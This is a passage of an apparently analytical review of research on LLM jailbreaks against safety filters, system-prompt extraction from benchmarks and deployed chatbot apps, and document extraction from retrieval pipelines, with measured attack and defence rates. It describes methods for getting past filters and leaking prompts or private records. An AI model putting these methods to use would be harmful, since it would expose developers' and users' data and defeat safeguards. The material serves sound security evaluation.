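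o3 had the lowest pass rates of the filters that could tell harmful prompts from harmless ones, but it blocked 14% of the harmless prompts and was slow. It took 7.22 seconds per sample and cost about one US cent, while LlamaGuard took 0.028 seconds. (The published table gives these times in seconds and the running text gives them in milliseconds. Seconds are far more plausible for a reasoning model.) LlamaGuard seems the best compromise of the six, and Xin and colleagues recommend it, along with OpenAI's moderation service, for routine use.

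Most chatbot requests are harmless, so even a false positive rate of 6% can produce more false alarms than correct flags. Suppose that 10 of every 1,000 requests are harmful. At the rates in the table, LlamaGuard would flag about 10 harmful requests and 59 harmless ones, so only about one flag in seven would be correct. Its published precision, the share of flagged prompts that were harmful, is 94% because half of the test prompts were harmful. The harmless test prompts were also unusually difficult, and included a request for a poem about the Holocaust and a question about common methods of suicide. Ordinary requests for recipes or help with spreadsheets would probably set off fewer false alarms, so a company would need to measure the rate on its own traffic.

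False positives also limit the claim that at least one filter can detect nearly every jailbreak in the study. A company has to choose its filters before it knows which attacks it will face. It could run several and block a request if any of them flags it, but the false positives would add up. Even without PromptGuard, the five remaining filters would together have blocked between 14% and 43% of the harmless test prompts, depending on how much their false positives overlapped.

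### Did earlier work overestimate the attacks?

Some attacks clearly succeed far less often against a system with a competent filter. TAP's success rate on Mistral-7B falls from 98% to at most 8% with LlamaGuard, with a modest rate of false positives. The pass rate wrongly counts failed attacks as passes, but that can't explain the fall, because it makes a filter look worse than it is. TAP's published success rates therefore greatly overstate the chance of getting harmful text out of a filtered product.

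However, the size of the overestimate depends on the filter. TAP's pass rate on Qwen2.5-7B was 9% with LlamaGuard and 54% with InjecGuard, although the two filters had the same false positive rate. Much of the difference is probably because InjecGuard's developers built it to catch injected instructions. It also missed more than half of the plain harmful prompts. OpenAI's moderation service let through 28% of TAP's attempts. Because TAP almost always succeeded against the model itself, at least 26% of the attempts must have both passed the filter and jailbroken the model.

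Like TAP, most of the attacks did not account for filters. Xin and colleagues note that many of the prompts were obviously malicious to a human reader, and that attacks that disguised the request more carefully held up better against some of the filters. Their conclusion therefore applies only to these attacks as published. Their limited budget for querying commercial services also ruled out large numbers of attempts.

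Existing filters did worse in another comparison. *DecipherGuard* (2025), which introduces a filter meant to detect disguised requests, applied ten jailbreaks to 1,879 unsafe prompts and tested several filters on the resulting 18,790. Its own filter blocked 94%, far more than LlamaGuard, the best of the existing filters. The developers had an interest in this result, and they measured only whether a filter blocked each prompt, not whether a model would have answered it. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that LlamaGuard would perform in other tests as it did in Xin and colleagues'.

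The age of the models also matters. All seven date from 2023 or 2024, and the weakest comply with almost any request once a jailbreak is applied. Newer open models did better in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, where fewer than one in five jailbreak prompts got an unsafe answer, although the prompts, attacks and judge were different. If newer models do resist more attacks, a filter has fewer successful attacks left to block and cannot lower the success rate by as much as the drop from 98% to 8%.

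Stronger models also make the pass rate less informative. If the bare success rate is 19% and the pass rate is 8%, the end-to-end success rate could be anywhere from 0 to 8%. This is already a problem with GPT-4o. TAP succeeded on 41% of goals against it and had a pass rate of 28% with LlamaGuard, so the filter could have stopped anywhere from just under a third of the successful attacks to all of them.

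### Grading the final answer

Having a judge grade the filtered system's output avoids relying on a pass rate. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, did this with 100 harmful prompts and seven safeguards, mainly on Vicuna-7B. They ran an automated attack similar to AutoDAN, adapted to the safeguard it faced, three times on each prompt. The attack succeeded in 74% of attempts with no safeguard and in 3% when a classifier in the LlamaGuard family checked the prompts and answers. This strongly supports the view that a good classifier can stop most attacks of this type.

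The other six safeguards were much less effective. One, which queries the model on several slightly altered copies of the prompt, lowered the attack success rate to 65%. The remaining five made no measurable difference. One of these five, which reads the model's internal activations, blocked 89% of plain harmful prompts but none of the attack prompts on Vicuna-7B. A filter's detection rate on ordinary harmful requests, such as the figures Xin and colleagues give for their six filters, may therefore be a poor guide to how well it blocks jailbreaks.

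Even the guard model's 3% applied only to one attack. Alotaibi and Ahmed tried a second one, in which an attacking model rewrites its own prompts, with about a thirtieth of the search budget. It succeeded 19% of the time against the same guard model protecting the same target model, about six times as often as the first attack.

Alotaibi and Ahmed used a safety-trained model as the judge, and it refused to grade 240 of the 8,003 responses, mostly ones where the attack had succeeded. They sent the ungraded responses to a second judge from another developer, which classed 167 of them as successful attacks. If they had counted the refusals as failed attacks instead, the success rate without a safeguard would have dropped from 74% to 66%. The rate with the guard model would have stayed at 3%, because the guard model had blocked nearly all the harmful answers before they reached the judge. The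 comparison would therefore have understated the guard model's benefit by eight percentage points.

Attacks may keep most of their success rate against weaker protections. In *ATTCK-R*, Rahman, Rohde and colleagues (2026) found that one prompt-based protection reduced a multi-turn attack's average success rate from 89.6% to 60.8%. They limit their claims to this single layer of protection and exclude production systems that use several layers.

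Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran all seven safeguards together, so that any one of them could block a request. Almost no attacks succeeded, but the combined system refused 83% of harmless test prompts. They had set the adjustable filters to block only 1% of a collection of ordinary instructions, but that rate did not hold for other harmless text. Testing the safeguards one at a time would have understated the false refusals, since an estimate from the separate results was 60%.

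## Extracting system prompts from benchmarks and from 1,200 deployed applications

Many developers build chatbot applications by writing a system prompt for someone else's model. Platforms such as OpenAI's GPT Store and Quora's Poe host thousands of these applications. The system prompt often contains most of the developer's work, so anyone who extracts it can copy the product. Researchers have measured prompt extraction on benchmarks, where they know the true prompt, and on live applications, where they usually don't. Most live applications leaked their prompts, at rates close to those on undefended benchmarks. Many jailbreaks, by contrast, failed once a competent filter was in place.

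### Raccoon: the same attacks with and without a defence

In *Raccoon*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested prompt extraction on seven models using the real system prompts of 197 GPTs, the custom chatbots in OpenAI's store. They sorted attacks into 14 categories, such as telling the model to disregard its earlier instructions, setting up an imaginary scenario, or disguising the request. They wrote three attacks for each category, 42 in all, and combined categories to make ten compound attacks.

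An attack succeeded if the answer contained more than 80% of the system prompt's words in the original order. Wang and colleagues ran the attacks first with no defence and then with each of 14 defences, which they had collected from social media, code repositories and the GPTs themselves. All 14 were text added to the system prompt to protect it, not filters outside the model.

The table gives the success rate of the strongest attack on each model. The defended figures are averages over the 14 defences.

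| Model | Single attack, no defence | Single attack, defended | Compound attack, no defence | Compound attack, defended |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-70B | 95% | 90% | 92% | 90% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 94% | 92% | 93% | 90% |
| Gemini Pro | 95% | 60% | 87% | 80% |
| GPT-3.5 (version 0613) | 91% | 61% | 91% | 77% |
| GPT-3.5 (version 1106) | 84% | 26% | 88% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 (version 0125) | 94% | 57% | 92% | 71% |
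| GPT-4 (version 1106) | 99% | 3% | 96% | 5% |

The undefended rates don't predict the defended ones. Of the models tested, GPT-4 had the highest attack success rate without a defence and by far the lowest with one. A plausible explanation is that GPT-4 follows instructions well, so it reveals its system prompt when a user asks unless the developer has told it to keep the prompt secret.

The defences also changed which attacks worked best. The best compound attack beat the best single attack on only one of the seven models without a defence, but on five of them with a defence. A researcher who tested only undefended models would have concluded that combining attacks rarely helps.

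These rates are too high for an attacker with one try, because Wang and colleagues picked the strongest attack after seeing the results. Success on undefended GPT-4 averaged 54% across the best attack from each category. But they are too low for an attacker who tries all 42 attacks, because that attacker would extract more prompts than the strongest attack did alone. The scoring rule may also miss leaks from attacks that ask for the prompt in translation or in code, because such an answer shares few words with the original unless someone converts it back before scoring.

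### Instructions and output filters

A year later, *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (Das, Amini and Wu, 2025) compared instructions with a filter as defenses. It tested three attacks on five models, using three collections of system prompts. An attack succeeded if the model's answer scored at least 0.9 for similarity in meaning to the true prompt, where 1 is identical.

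They tested three defences. The first added a safety instruction to the system prompt, and the second put safety instructions both before and after it. The third was an output filter, which replaced the answer with a refusal if it contained the whole system prompt or a long enough piece of it. The table gives the range of success rates over the attacks and prompt collections:

| Model | No defence | One instruction | Instructions before and after | Output filter |
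|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3 | 67–99% | 0–17% | 0–5% | 0–32% |
| Falcon-3 | 54–95% | 1–79% | 0–6% | 0.5–7% |
| Gemma-2 | 68–89% | 65–75% | 19–68% | 0–21% |
| GPT-4 | 46–99% | 0% | 0–1% | 0–0.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 29–80% | 0% | 0% | 0–2% |

Das and colleagues conclude that instructions alone may not be a strong enough defence. Their results support this for Gemma-2, where a single instruction barely helped, and for Falcon-3 on one of the three prompt collections. The same instruction stopped every attack on GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, which agrees with Raccoon's result for GPT-4. These results suggest that how well an instruction works depends mostly on the model. The Gemma-2 result may not apply to ordinary Gemma-2, because Das and colleagues cite TxGemma, a version adapted for research on medical therapies.

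The single-instruction figures need some caution because, for every model and prompt collection, the published success rate is identical for all three attacks, often to two decimal places. All three have a rate of 6.96% on Llama-3 and 78.70% on Falcon-3, for example. Different attacks are unlikely to match this closely, so Das and colleagues may have measured one attack and entered the result three times.

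The output filter worked well on all five models. It has an advantage over a filter for harmful content because the developer knows exactly what text to protect. The filter only has to compare the answer with that text, and nothing the user writes can turn off this comparison. It was weakest on the collection with very short prompts, where one attack still succeeded 32% of the time on Llama-3.

The test was also easy for the filter because the attacks asked for an exact copy of the system prompt, which is what the filter checks for. All five of Das and colleagues' measures concern extraction, so their results do not show how often the filter would block a harmless answer.

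### LeakBench: leakage and usefulness

A defence could score perfectly on either of these benchmarks by making the application useless. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* (Yang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduced LeakBench, which measures usefulness as well as leakage. It contains 50 system prompts from public sources, 200 attack queries for each of three small open models, and about 100 ordinary requests for each system prompt. GPT-4.1 rated how much of the system prompt each answer revealed and how well the model answered ordinary requests, each on a scale from 1 to 10.

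Yang and colleagues tested seven existing defences of three kinds:

- Four change the wording of the system prompt. They add random rare words, repetitive filler, a decoy prompt, or a limit on how much text the model may refer to.

- PromptKeeper examines the answer. It calculates how probable the answer would be in normal use and has the model write another if the result is unusual.

- PromptObfuscation and SysVec remove the readable prompt altogether and replace it with numbers that should have the same effect on the model.

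They also tested a plain instruction and AREA, a defence of their own. AREA keeps the system prompt and the instruction, and adds a short sequence of trained numbers after them. These are the results on Llama-3.1-8B:

| Defence | Leakage (1–10, lower is better) | Usefulness (1–10, higher is better) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Plain instruction | 6.14 | 7.64 |
| Random insertion | 6.02 | 7.13 |
| Repeated filler | 5.63 | 7.42 |
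| Decoy prompt | 6.20 | 7.21 |
| Limited reference | 7.09 | 7.59 |
| PromptKeeper | 5.85 | 5.57 |
| PromptObfuscation | 1.12 | 5.34 |
| SysVec | 1.11 | 4.36 |
| AREA | 1.40 | 7.13 |

The four wording changes did little or no better than a plain instruction. PromptObfuscation and SysVec almost eliminated leakage, but they made the application much worse at following its own instructions. PromptKeeper worked better on the other two models, Llama-2 and Mistral, with leakage scores of 2.58 and 2.53, but its usefulness scores were only 3.99 and 4.45. Yang and colleagues attribute the low usefulness to false positives. PromptKeeper relies on ordinary answers being similar to one another, and answers to open-ended requests vary too much.

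This is a weakness of PromptKeeper's statistical test and may not apply to output filters in general. LeakBench does not include a filter like the one Das and colleagues used, which compares the answer with the actual prompt and would probably interfere less with ordinary answers.

A filter built for a different attack doesn't reliably catch prompt extraction either. DataSentinel, which detects prompt injections, flagged only 38.3% of LeakBench's attack queries. Many of these queries politely ask the model to repeat earlier text and contain nothing that looks like an attempt to hijack it.

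AREA has the best balance of the defences in the table, though its developers also built the benchmark. Its low leakage score is an average over queries, so some attacks could still succeed. If 4% of the queries (8 out of 200) extracted the whole prompt and the rest extracted nothing, the average would be about 1.4, but an attacker needs only one successful query. On the same assumption, a plain instruction's score of 6.14 would correspond to full extraction by 57% of queries. These percentages are only illustrations, because real answers also include partial leaks, but they show that an average score can't be compared directly with the share of applications that leak.

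### Why instructions fail

Yang and colleagues looked for an explanation in the models' attention mechanism, which gives each earlier piece of text a weight when the model chooses its next word. They calculated the share of attention that went to the defensive instruction rather than the attack query:

instruction's share = A_def ÷ (A_def + A_adv)

Here A_def is the average weight on the instruction's tokens, the short pieces into which a model divides text, and A_adv is the average weight on the query's tokens. Over 200,000 test cases per model, the instruction's share tended to be lower in attacks that succeeded. Yang and colleagues call this attention drift, and they trace it to small differences in the raw scores from which the model computes the weights. The computation uses an exponential function, so a small difference in scores becomes a larger difference in attention. They approximate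 the ratio of attention on the query to attention on the instruction as

exp(μ_A − μ_D) × (n_A × ρ_A) ÷ (n_D × ρ_D)

The subscripts A and D stand for the query and the instruction, n is the number of tokens, ρ is the share of tokens with a non-negative score, and μ is the average of those scores.

However, this formula implies only a modest effect. With the published averages, a query token receives about 20% more attention than an instruction token on the two Llama models, and about 64% more on Mistral. The approximation can understate the difference when scores vary widely, but these figures do not clearly show that attention alone determines whether the prompt leaks. Low attention to the instruction may accompany the model's answer to the query without causing it.

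Yang and colleagues trained AREA both to increase attention to the instruction and to produce a fixed refusal when attacked. Leaving out the refusal training clearly weakened the defence, so increased attention alone doesn't fully explain AREA's success.

### The test of 1,200 applications

Yang and colleagues also tested live applications. They selected 200 from each of six platforms: the GPT Store, Poe, ByteDance's Coze, Alibaba's Tongyi Agent Platform, Baidu's AgentBuilder and Tencent's Yuanqi. The applications varied in popularity and use. The researchers sent attack queries already published by security communities through each application's public interface, repeating each query ten times.

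Of the 1,200 applications, 1,064 (88.7%) leaked their system prompts. Rates ranged from 81.0% to 93.5% across platforms, which Yang and colleagues don't name in these results. With 200 applications per platform, chance alone could move each rate by three to five percentage points, so the gap between the lowest and highest rates is probably real, but most of the smaller differences may not be.

The attack used fixed queries that anyone could have copied. A skilled attacker who adapted them to each application would presumably do at least as well.

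### Confirming a leak without the true prompt

A model may respond to an extraction attempt by inventing a plausible prompt, and Yang and colleagues didn't have the true prompts to compare the answers with. They used two methods to distinguish real prompts from invented ones.

When a developer had left contact details, the researchers asked whether the extracted text was genuine. Otherwise, they treated it as a possible leak if the same query produced text with the same meaning in at least seven of ten tries. Two researchers then reviewed the records separately, and they counted the application as leaking only if both agreed.

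They contacted 368 developers, so unless some of these owned several applications, at least 696 of the 1,064 results must rest on consistency across repeated tries. That is reasonable evidence, because invented details should change from one try to the next, but some inventions would be consistent. A travel application may produce much the same invented instructions for a travel planner ten times because its purpose is obvious. A decoy prompt would also be consistent, so the test would count a successful defence as a leak.

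The seven-in-ten rule also misses real leaks, because an application that leaked only occasionally would count as secure unless another query worked more reliably. A query that extracts the prompt half the time has only a 17% chance of succeeding at least seven times in ten, but it will almost certainly succeed at least once. One success might be enough for an attacker, although it would be harder to recognise as genuine.

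Some of the leaked text can't have been invented, including a working mapping-service key that the developer cancelled after hearing from the researchers. The finding that most of these applications leak seems reliable, but the 88.7% figure is less precise than the sample size suggests. It is also a poor guide to how much of each prompt leaked, because the consistency test did not require a complete or exact copy.

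### Deployed is not the same as defended

A deployed application may have no defences, so this result does not show that defences fail in the real world. A product with thousands of users whose developer only wrote a system prompt may be much less protected than a benchmark with a good output filter.

About 52% of the leaking applications had an instruction not to reveal the prompt, and the rest evidently had none. The published results do not show whether any of the platforms ran an output filter. The 88.7% is therefore an average over applications with different levels of protection.

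The 52% figure alone doesn't show how well the instructions worked. The prompts of the 136 applications that did not leak remained hidden, so it is unknown how many contained such an instruction. Instructions may have helped if all 136 had one, but would appear to have made leaks more likely if none did.

The range of possible answers is fairly narrow, however, because so few applications resisted. About 553 leaking applications had an instruction and about 511 had none. The table shows what the leak rates would be under three assumptions about the other 136:

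| Share of the 136 with an instruction | Leak rate with an instruction | Leak rate without one |
|---|---:|---:|
| All | 80% | 100% |
| 52% | 89% | 89% |
| None | 100% | 79% |

Even in the most favourable case, four out of five applications that had an instruction leaked their system prompts. The comparison can't show what effect the instructions had, because developers who write them may also choose different models or write longer prompts. A fair test would run copies of the same application with and without the instruction.

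This seems to conflict with the benchmarks. In Raccoon, an instruction cut the best attack's success on GPT-4 to 5% or less, and in Das and colleagues' tests it cut success to zero. Yet at least 81% of applications in the GPT Store, which runs on OpenAI's models, leaked their system prompts. The results don't include the share of applications with an instruction on each platform, so the GPT Store's share may have been lower than average. There are other likely reasons for the difference.

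Raccoon's 5% is the success rate of one attack on one try, whereas the field test sent a whole set of queries ten times each, and repeated attempts can turn a low success rate into a high one. The attacks also differed. Raccoon's date from 2024, while Yang and colleagues drew on collections that other people had continued to improve. The defensive instructions that developers wrote may also have been weaker than Raccoon's 14 templates. Wang and colleagues found that the length of a defence made a significant difference to its success.

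### Earlier field tests

While building Raccoon, Wang and colleagues picked 200 GPTs at random and obtained the system prompts of 197. The other three had expired links or were duplicates. They say they acquired the prompts "manually". If that means by querying the GPTs, every working GPT in the sample leaked its prompt. Some of the GPTs evidently had a defence, because the team took some of its defence templates from these prompts.

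*PLEAK* (Hui, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) compares a benchmark with live applications more formally. In its attack, PLeak, the attacker runs an automated search on a model they control to find queries that also work on other models. PLeak recovered the exact system prompt 82% of the time on average in offline tests with five models and five collections of prompts, and from 68% of 50 live applications on Poe.

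Hui and colleagues ran four older attacks on the same targets. The offline figures below are averages over the 25 combinations of model and prompt collection:

| Attack | Exact prompt recovered offline | Exact prompt recovered on Poe |
|---|---:|---:|
| Hand-written queries first tested on GPT-3 | 9% | 2% |
| Hand-written queries collected online | 8% | 20% |
| GCG, adapted for prompt extraction | 19% | 8% |
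| AutoDAN, adapted for prompt extraction | 11% | 18% |
| PLeak | 82% | 68% |

Two attacks did better on live applications than offline, and three did worse. One probable reason for the better results is that the offline tests used models such as GPT-J and OPT, which are poor at following instructions. A plain-language query can fail on these models for that reason and then succeed on the more capable models behind Poe. In that case, the undefended harness would understate the danger.

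PLeak's drop from 82% to 68% isn't a like-for-like comparison, because on Poe Hui and colleagues added a step designed for applications that filter their answers. They estimate that this step raised the share of answers containing the full prompt by about 50 percentage points, to 72%. Without it, PLeak would have done far worse on Poe than offline. The researchers didn't know whether Poe or the developers had installed a filter, and suggest that something meant to improve the applications' performance may have acted as an unintended defence.

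The choice of applications also favoured the attack. Hui and colleagues needed the true prompts for scoring, so they chose applications whose developers had made them public. Those developers had little reason to instruct their applications to keep the prompts secret. Hui and colleagues report that PLeak performed equally well on hidden prompts, but they tested this on their own application, which isn't evidence of how other developers protect theirs. With only 50 applications, the uncertainty is also large, from about 54% to 79%.

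Hui and colleagues reported a 68% success rate, counting only exact matches on applications with public prompts. Yang and colleagues tested applications with hidden prompts and accepted text with a consistent meaning. Because of these differences, the higher rate in the later test doesn't show that applications have become less secure.

Hui and colleagues also tested defences. After they added an instruction to ignore requests for the system prompt, PLeak still extracted 91% of the prompts in one offline collection, while none of the older attacks extracted more than 24%. When they filtered out any sentence in the Poe applications' answers that appeared in the system prompt, PLeak recovered the exact prompt from 30% of the applications, while the older attacks recovered no exact prompts. Das and colleagues' filter let through much less, but their attacks were not designed to get around a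 filter.

Das and colleagues claim that their attack is stronger than PLeak, with exact recovery rates of 87% against 73% on Llama and 72% against 60% on Falcon. They took PLeak's figures from Hui and colleagues' paper, which used Llama-2 and the original Falcon, but ran their own experiments on Llama-3 and Falcon-3. The newer models may be better at repeating a prompt on request, so these figures don't show which attack is stronger.

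*PROMPTFUZZ* (Yu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) started from a benchmark in which every target was defended. The targets came from TensorTrust, an online competition in which people write instructions to guard a secret access code while others try to extract it. Yu and colleagues chose 150 of these defences, all running on GPT-3.5. Their method, PromptFuzz, generates many variations of human-written attacks and keeps developing those that work best.

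The best single attack extracted the code from 65% of the 150 defences. At least one of the five best attacks worked on 84%, and at least one of all the generated attacks worked on 93%. For the 80 human-written attacks used as a starting point, the same three rates were 21%, 44% and 75%. The defences were the same throughout, so published rates of 21% and 93% could both be correct for them.

Outside the benchmark, PromptFuzz's attacks put Yu and colleagues seventh among more than 4,000 accounts within two hours in the live competition. Yu and colleagues also tried the attacks on real applications, which they report were vulnerable.

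### What leaked and how serious it was

All the leaked prompts in Yang and colleagues' field test revealed how the application worked, in enough detail for someone to copy it. A small share also revealed something more sensitive:

- 5.1% contained details of workflows, such as which tools the application calls and with what inputs
- 4.7% contained material from the application's knowledge base, including private documents
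- 2.9% contained the developer's personal information, such as a home address or phone number
- 1.6% contained credentials or private access details, such as keys for paid services
- 0.8% contained internal rules for resisting jailbreaks and prompt injection, mostly on one platform

Yang and colleagues' own percentages don't support their claim that leaked prompts "frequently" contain sensitive information such as developers' identities and service keys. The 1.6% is about 17 of 1,064 applications. Most developers lost only the prompt itself, and how much that matters depends on how hard it would be for a competitor to write a similar one.

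The few serious leaks could do great harm to those affected. The mapping key came from a popular travel-planning application, and anyone who extracted it could have used the mapping service at the developer's expense. A leaked prompt can also help with a further attack. Yang and colleagues cite a vulnerability in Windsurf, an AI coding application, whose prompt revealed details of a poorly protected tool that an attacker could use to steal configuration files.

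All six platforms acknowledged the findings. Alibaba and Baidu rated them as medium-severity vulnerabilities and paid rewards, while the other four assigned no severity. OpenAI's public policy is that problems with a model's behaviour don't suit a bug bounty programme because developers can't fix them one by one.

Many of the developers who replied were surprised that users could see their system prompts. Some removed personal information or cancelled exposed keys. These measures protect the most sensitive material even if the prompt still leaks, and they don't depend on the model following an instruction.

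## Attacks on retrieval systems, with a fixed input and with the whole pipeline

A RAG system gives the model only the few documents it selects for each question, whereas the system prompt is always there to extract. That selection can defeat or help an attack before any guardrail acts. A researcher who gives the model a chosen document skips the selection step, and so isn't testing the system as deployed.

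### Retriever, reranker, generator

Suppose a shopper asks an online shop's assistant for a quiet kettle. A retriever first searches the whole catalogue quickly and returns the closest matches. Some retrievers compare words. BM25, a standard formula for this, gives high scores to documents that contain the query's rarer words. Dense retrievers use a small model to turn each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and return the documents whose embeddings are most similar to the query's.

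A reranker, often a language model, then compares the retrieved documents with the query more carefully and reorders them. It is too slow to run on a whole catalogue, so it may process only ten documents. The top few go to the generator, the language model that writes the answer. Simpler systems have no reranker.

An attacker can insert text into this pipeline through the question, for document extraction, or through one of the documents, for prompt injection.

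### A benchmark for document extraction

*Benchmarking Knowledge-Extraction Attack and Defense on Retrieval-Augmented Generation (RAG)* (Qi, Sahu and colleagues, KDD 2026) compared six extraction attacks and four defences under the same conditions. The document stores came from four collections: medical questions and answers from HealthCareMagic, emails from Enron, Harry Potter texts, and short descriptions of Pokémon. The generators included GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two small open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Each attack sent 200 queries, and the retriever returned three documents for each query.

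Five of the attacks use the same explicit command to repeat the retrieved text, and they differ only in how they steer the search:

- RandomText and RandomToken use random sentences and random strings of tokens.

- RandomEmb aims at random points in the range of embeddings typical of ordinary English.

- DGEA steers each query away from what it has already extracted.

- CopyBreak alternates between new topics and text that continues what it has already extracted.

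The sixth attack, IKEA, gives no such command. It asks ordinary-looking questions about the subject of the store and adapts them to the answers.

Qi and colleagues define the attack success rate as the share of queries that get an informative answer when the retriever has returned at least one document the attacker wants. They also calculate an extraction rate, which is the number of different documents that the answers closely reproduce, divided by the number of documents retrieved. With 200 queries and three documents per query, the divisor is 600. DGEA's extraction rate on the undefended medical store was 58.2%, or about 349 different records. Because 200 queries can extract at most 600 records, however many the store holds, this rate is not the share of the store extracted.

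Attack success rate and extraction rate can differ widely. RandomText had a 100% attack success rate on the medical store but an extraction rate of 4%, because the retriever kept returning the same few records. DGEA also had a 100% attack success rate, and it extracted almost 15 times as much.

### Four defences against six attacks

The four defences act at different stages:

- A query block uses a language model to classify each query before retrieval and rejects suspected extraction attempts.

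- A similarity threshold discards retrieved documents that match the query poorly. An ordinary retriever returns its three best matches even if all three are bad.

- A system-prompt block instructs the generator not to reveal sensitive information or raw data from the documents.

- A summary defence instructs the generator to answer with a short summary in its own words, or to report that the documents contain nothing relevant.

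These are the extraction rates on the medical store:

| Attack | No defence | System-prompt block | Summary | Similarity threshold | Query block |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| RandomText | 4.0% | 4.0% | 2.7% | 0.3% | 0% |
| RandomToken | 14.7% | 12.7% | 5.3% | 1.8% | 0% |
| RandomEmb | 41.0% | 28.7% | 10.8% | 7.7% | 0% |
| DGEA | 58.2% | 42.7% | 12.8% | 4.7% | 0% |
| CopyBreak | 22.5% | 15.0% | 7.5% | 16.2% | 0% |
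| IKEA | 8.8% | 3.0% | 8.5% | 4.0% | 9.2% |

The query block completely stopped five of the six attacks on all four stores. But those five attacks share one command, so this is closer to one successful detection than to five. The block made no real difference to the sixth, IKEA, which still got informative answers to between 93% and 100% of its queries, so leaving IKEA out of the benchmark would have made the block look like a complete solution.

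IKEA's low extraction rates probably understate how much information the attack extracts. With the query block on, its queries to the medical store retrieved about 312 different records, but the answers closely reproduced only about 55 of them. The rest may have leaked in paraphrase, which could still reveal a patient's diagnosis.

The similarity threshold's effect varied widely with the documents. It cut DGEA's extraction rate from 33.0% to 0.5% on the Pokémon store, but only from 86.7% to 67.2% on the Enron emails. It also did little against CopyBreak, whose queries resemble the stored text. Averaged over the four stores, extraction rates with the threshold were 23% for DGEA and 22% for CopyBreak, compared with 26% and 14% with the summary defence. These rates don't support Qi and colleagues' description of thresholding as the strongest protection.

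Summarising had a mixed effect on IKEA. On the medical store, the share of IKEA's queries that got an informative answer fell from 100% to 43.5%, but the extraction rate barely changed. On the Harry Potter store, the extraction rate rose from 11% to 16%. One possible reason is that a summary keeps to the retrieved text, whereas an ordinary answer may mix in the model's general knowledge.

The system-prompt block worked best on private material. With the block in place, DGEA's attack success rate was 35% on the Enron emails, 73.5% on the medical store, 92.5% on Harry Potter and 100% on Pokémon. This makes sense, since the instruction concerns sensitive information and the Pokémon data contains none. Qi and colleagues suggest that safety training also makes models refuse more often when the retrieved text is private. Researchers often fill a test harness with public text to avoid exposing anyone's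 data, which could make this defence look useless and overstate how easily an attacker would get medical records.

Testing with a weak generator can make an attack look less dangerous than it is, as the tests on Poe suggested for system prompts. When an attack told the models to reproduce the documents, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini did so more faithfully than the small open models. Qi and colleagues attribute this to better instruction-following.

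A smaller test in two other languages gave broadly similar results. Summarising reduced RandomToken's word-for-word copying from 100% to 4% on a Vietnamese medical store, but only from 61% to 36% on a Chinese one.

### What the defences cost in usefulness

The similarity threshold can discard documents that a legitimate user needs. Qi and colleagues measured this effect using recall, the share of relevant documents that the retriever still returns for ordinary questions. Recall began to fall at a threshold of 0.3 and dropped substantially at 0.5.

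With a similarity threshold of 0.3, the three random attacks and DGEA retrieved far fewer documents, while CopyBreak and IKEA retrieved only slightly fewer. At 0.5, the attacks retrieved almost nothing. On the medical store, the similarity scores for CopyBreak and IKEA centred on about 0.4, so a threshold high enough to stop them would also hurt ordinary users. Qi and colleagues consider 0.3 a good balance and 0.5 suitable for developers who can accept a less useful system.

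Their main comparison scores only the attacks, so it doesn't measure how much the other three defences would reduce the system's usefulness. The instructions they used suggest the reduction could be large. The system-prompt block tells the generator to rely on its general knowledge and not to state details that come only from the database. Supplying those details is the main purpose of a RAG system, so an assistant that followed the instruction would often be no more useful than a model without documents.

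The query block's instructions treat a request to summarise a whole document as malicious, although many people use RAG systems for that. The summary defence is probably the least disruptive of the three, but it would not give a lawyer the exact wording of a clause. In LeakBench, the defences that nearly eliminated prompt leakage also made applications much less useful, and the same could be true here. A developer who softened these instructions to keep a product usable might lose some protection.

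### What the attacker knows

DGEA's high extraction rates depend on the attacker having the same embedding model as the target. Qi and colleagues tested every pairing of three embedding models, and DGEA retrieved far fewer distinct documents when the attacker's model differed from the target's. IKEA and CopyBreak did about equally well whether or not the models matched, because their queries are in natural language, which different embedding models represent in similar ways. DGEA's 58.2% would therefore overstate the risk from an outsider who had to guess the embedding model, even if the product had no defences.

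The published attacks could also have been stronger. Qi and colleagues changed all six so that each new query also differed from earlier ones. With no defence, the share of retrievals that produced a new document rose from 56.9% to 71.8% for RandomEmb and from 24.5% to 35.5% for IKEA. With the threshold in place, RandomEmb's share rose from 28.7% to 36.8%. This change improved the search in general, and an attacker who adapted to a particular defence might gain more.

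### An earlier test on a live product

The benchmark's defences are ones that the researchers added themselves. Two years earlier, another team had compared undefended harnesses with a commercial service. Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, first attacked RAG systems they had built from ten open models and 1,165 recent Wikipedia articles. (The two lead researchers named Qi are different people.)

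All of these systems leaked. The 2024 team used ROUGE-L, a score from 0 to 100 for words shared in the same order, to measure how closely the answers matched the retrieved text. The average was 80 for the smallest Llama-2 model and 99 for Qwen1.5-72B, and the lowest was 46. When the team told a Llama-3 model in its system prompt not to repeat anything from the documents, the share of the text that the attack reconstructed fell only from 88.9% to 87.6%. Changing how the model processes the order of its input worked better, and with both measures the share fell to 52.3%.

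The same simple attack failed on OpenAI's GPTs, which let developers attach files. The GPTs either refused or returned nothing. On this evidence alone, the danger would seem to be much smaller than the harness results implied.

The team then designed a different attack for GPTs and tried it on 25 of them, in fields such as law, finance and medicine. It extracted text from the attached files of all 25, taking one query for 17 of them and two for the other eight. With a sample of 25, the true share of vulnerable GPTs could have been as low as about 86%.

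These results don't measure how much the product's protections helped, because the attack changed along with the target. The researchers also couldn't tell whether the early refusals came from the model's training or from a filter. But the results do show how misleading a failed static attack can be, since a tester who stopped after the first attack would have reported a success rate near zero for a product that leaked every time under the second attack. Both tests are from March 2024, and the rates may not apply to GPTs today.

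Leaking some text is also much easier than leaking a whole store. In *Follow My Instruction and Spill the Beans*, 100 queries recovered 41.73% of a 77,000-word Harry Potter book from one GPT, or roughly 32,000 words. Another 100 queries recovered only 3.22% of a 1,569,000-word Wikipedia collection from a second GPT, but this was more text, roughly 51,000 words. The difference in rates mostly reflects the size of the stores.

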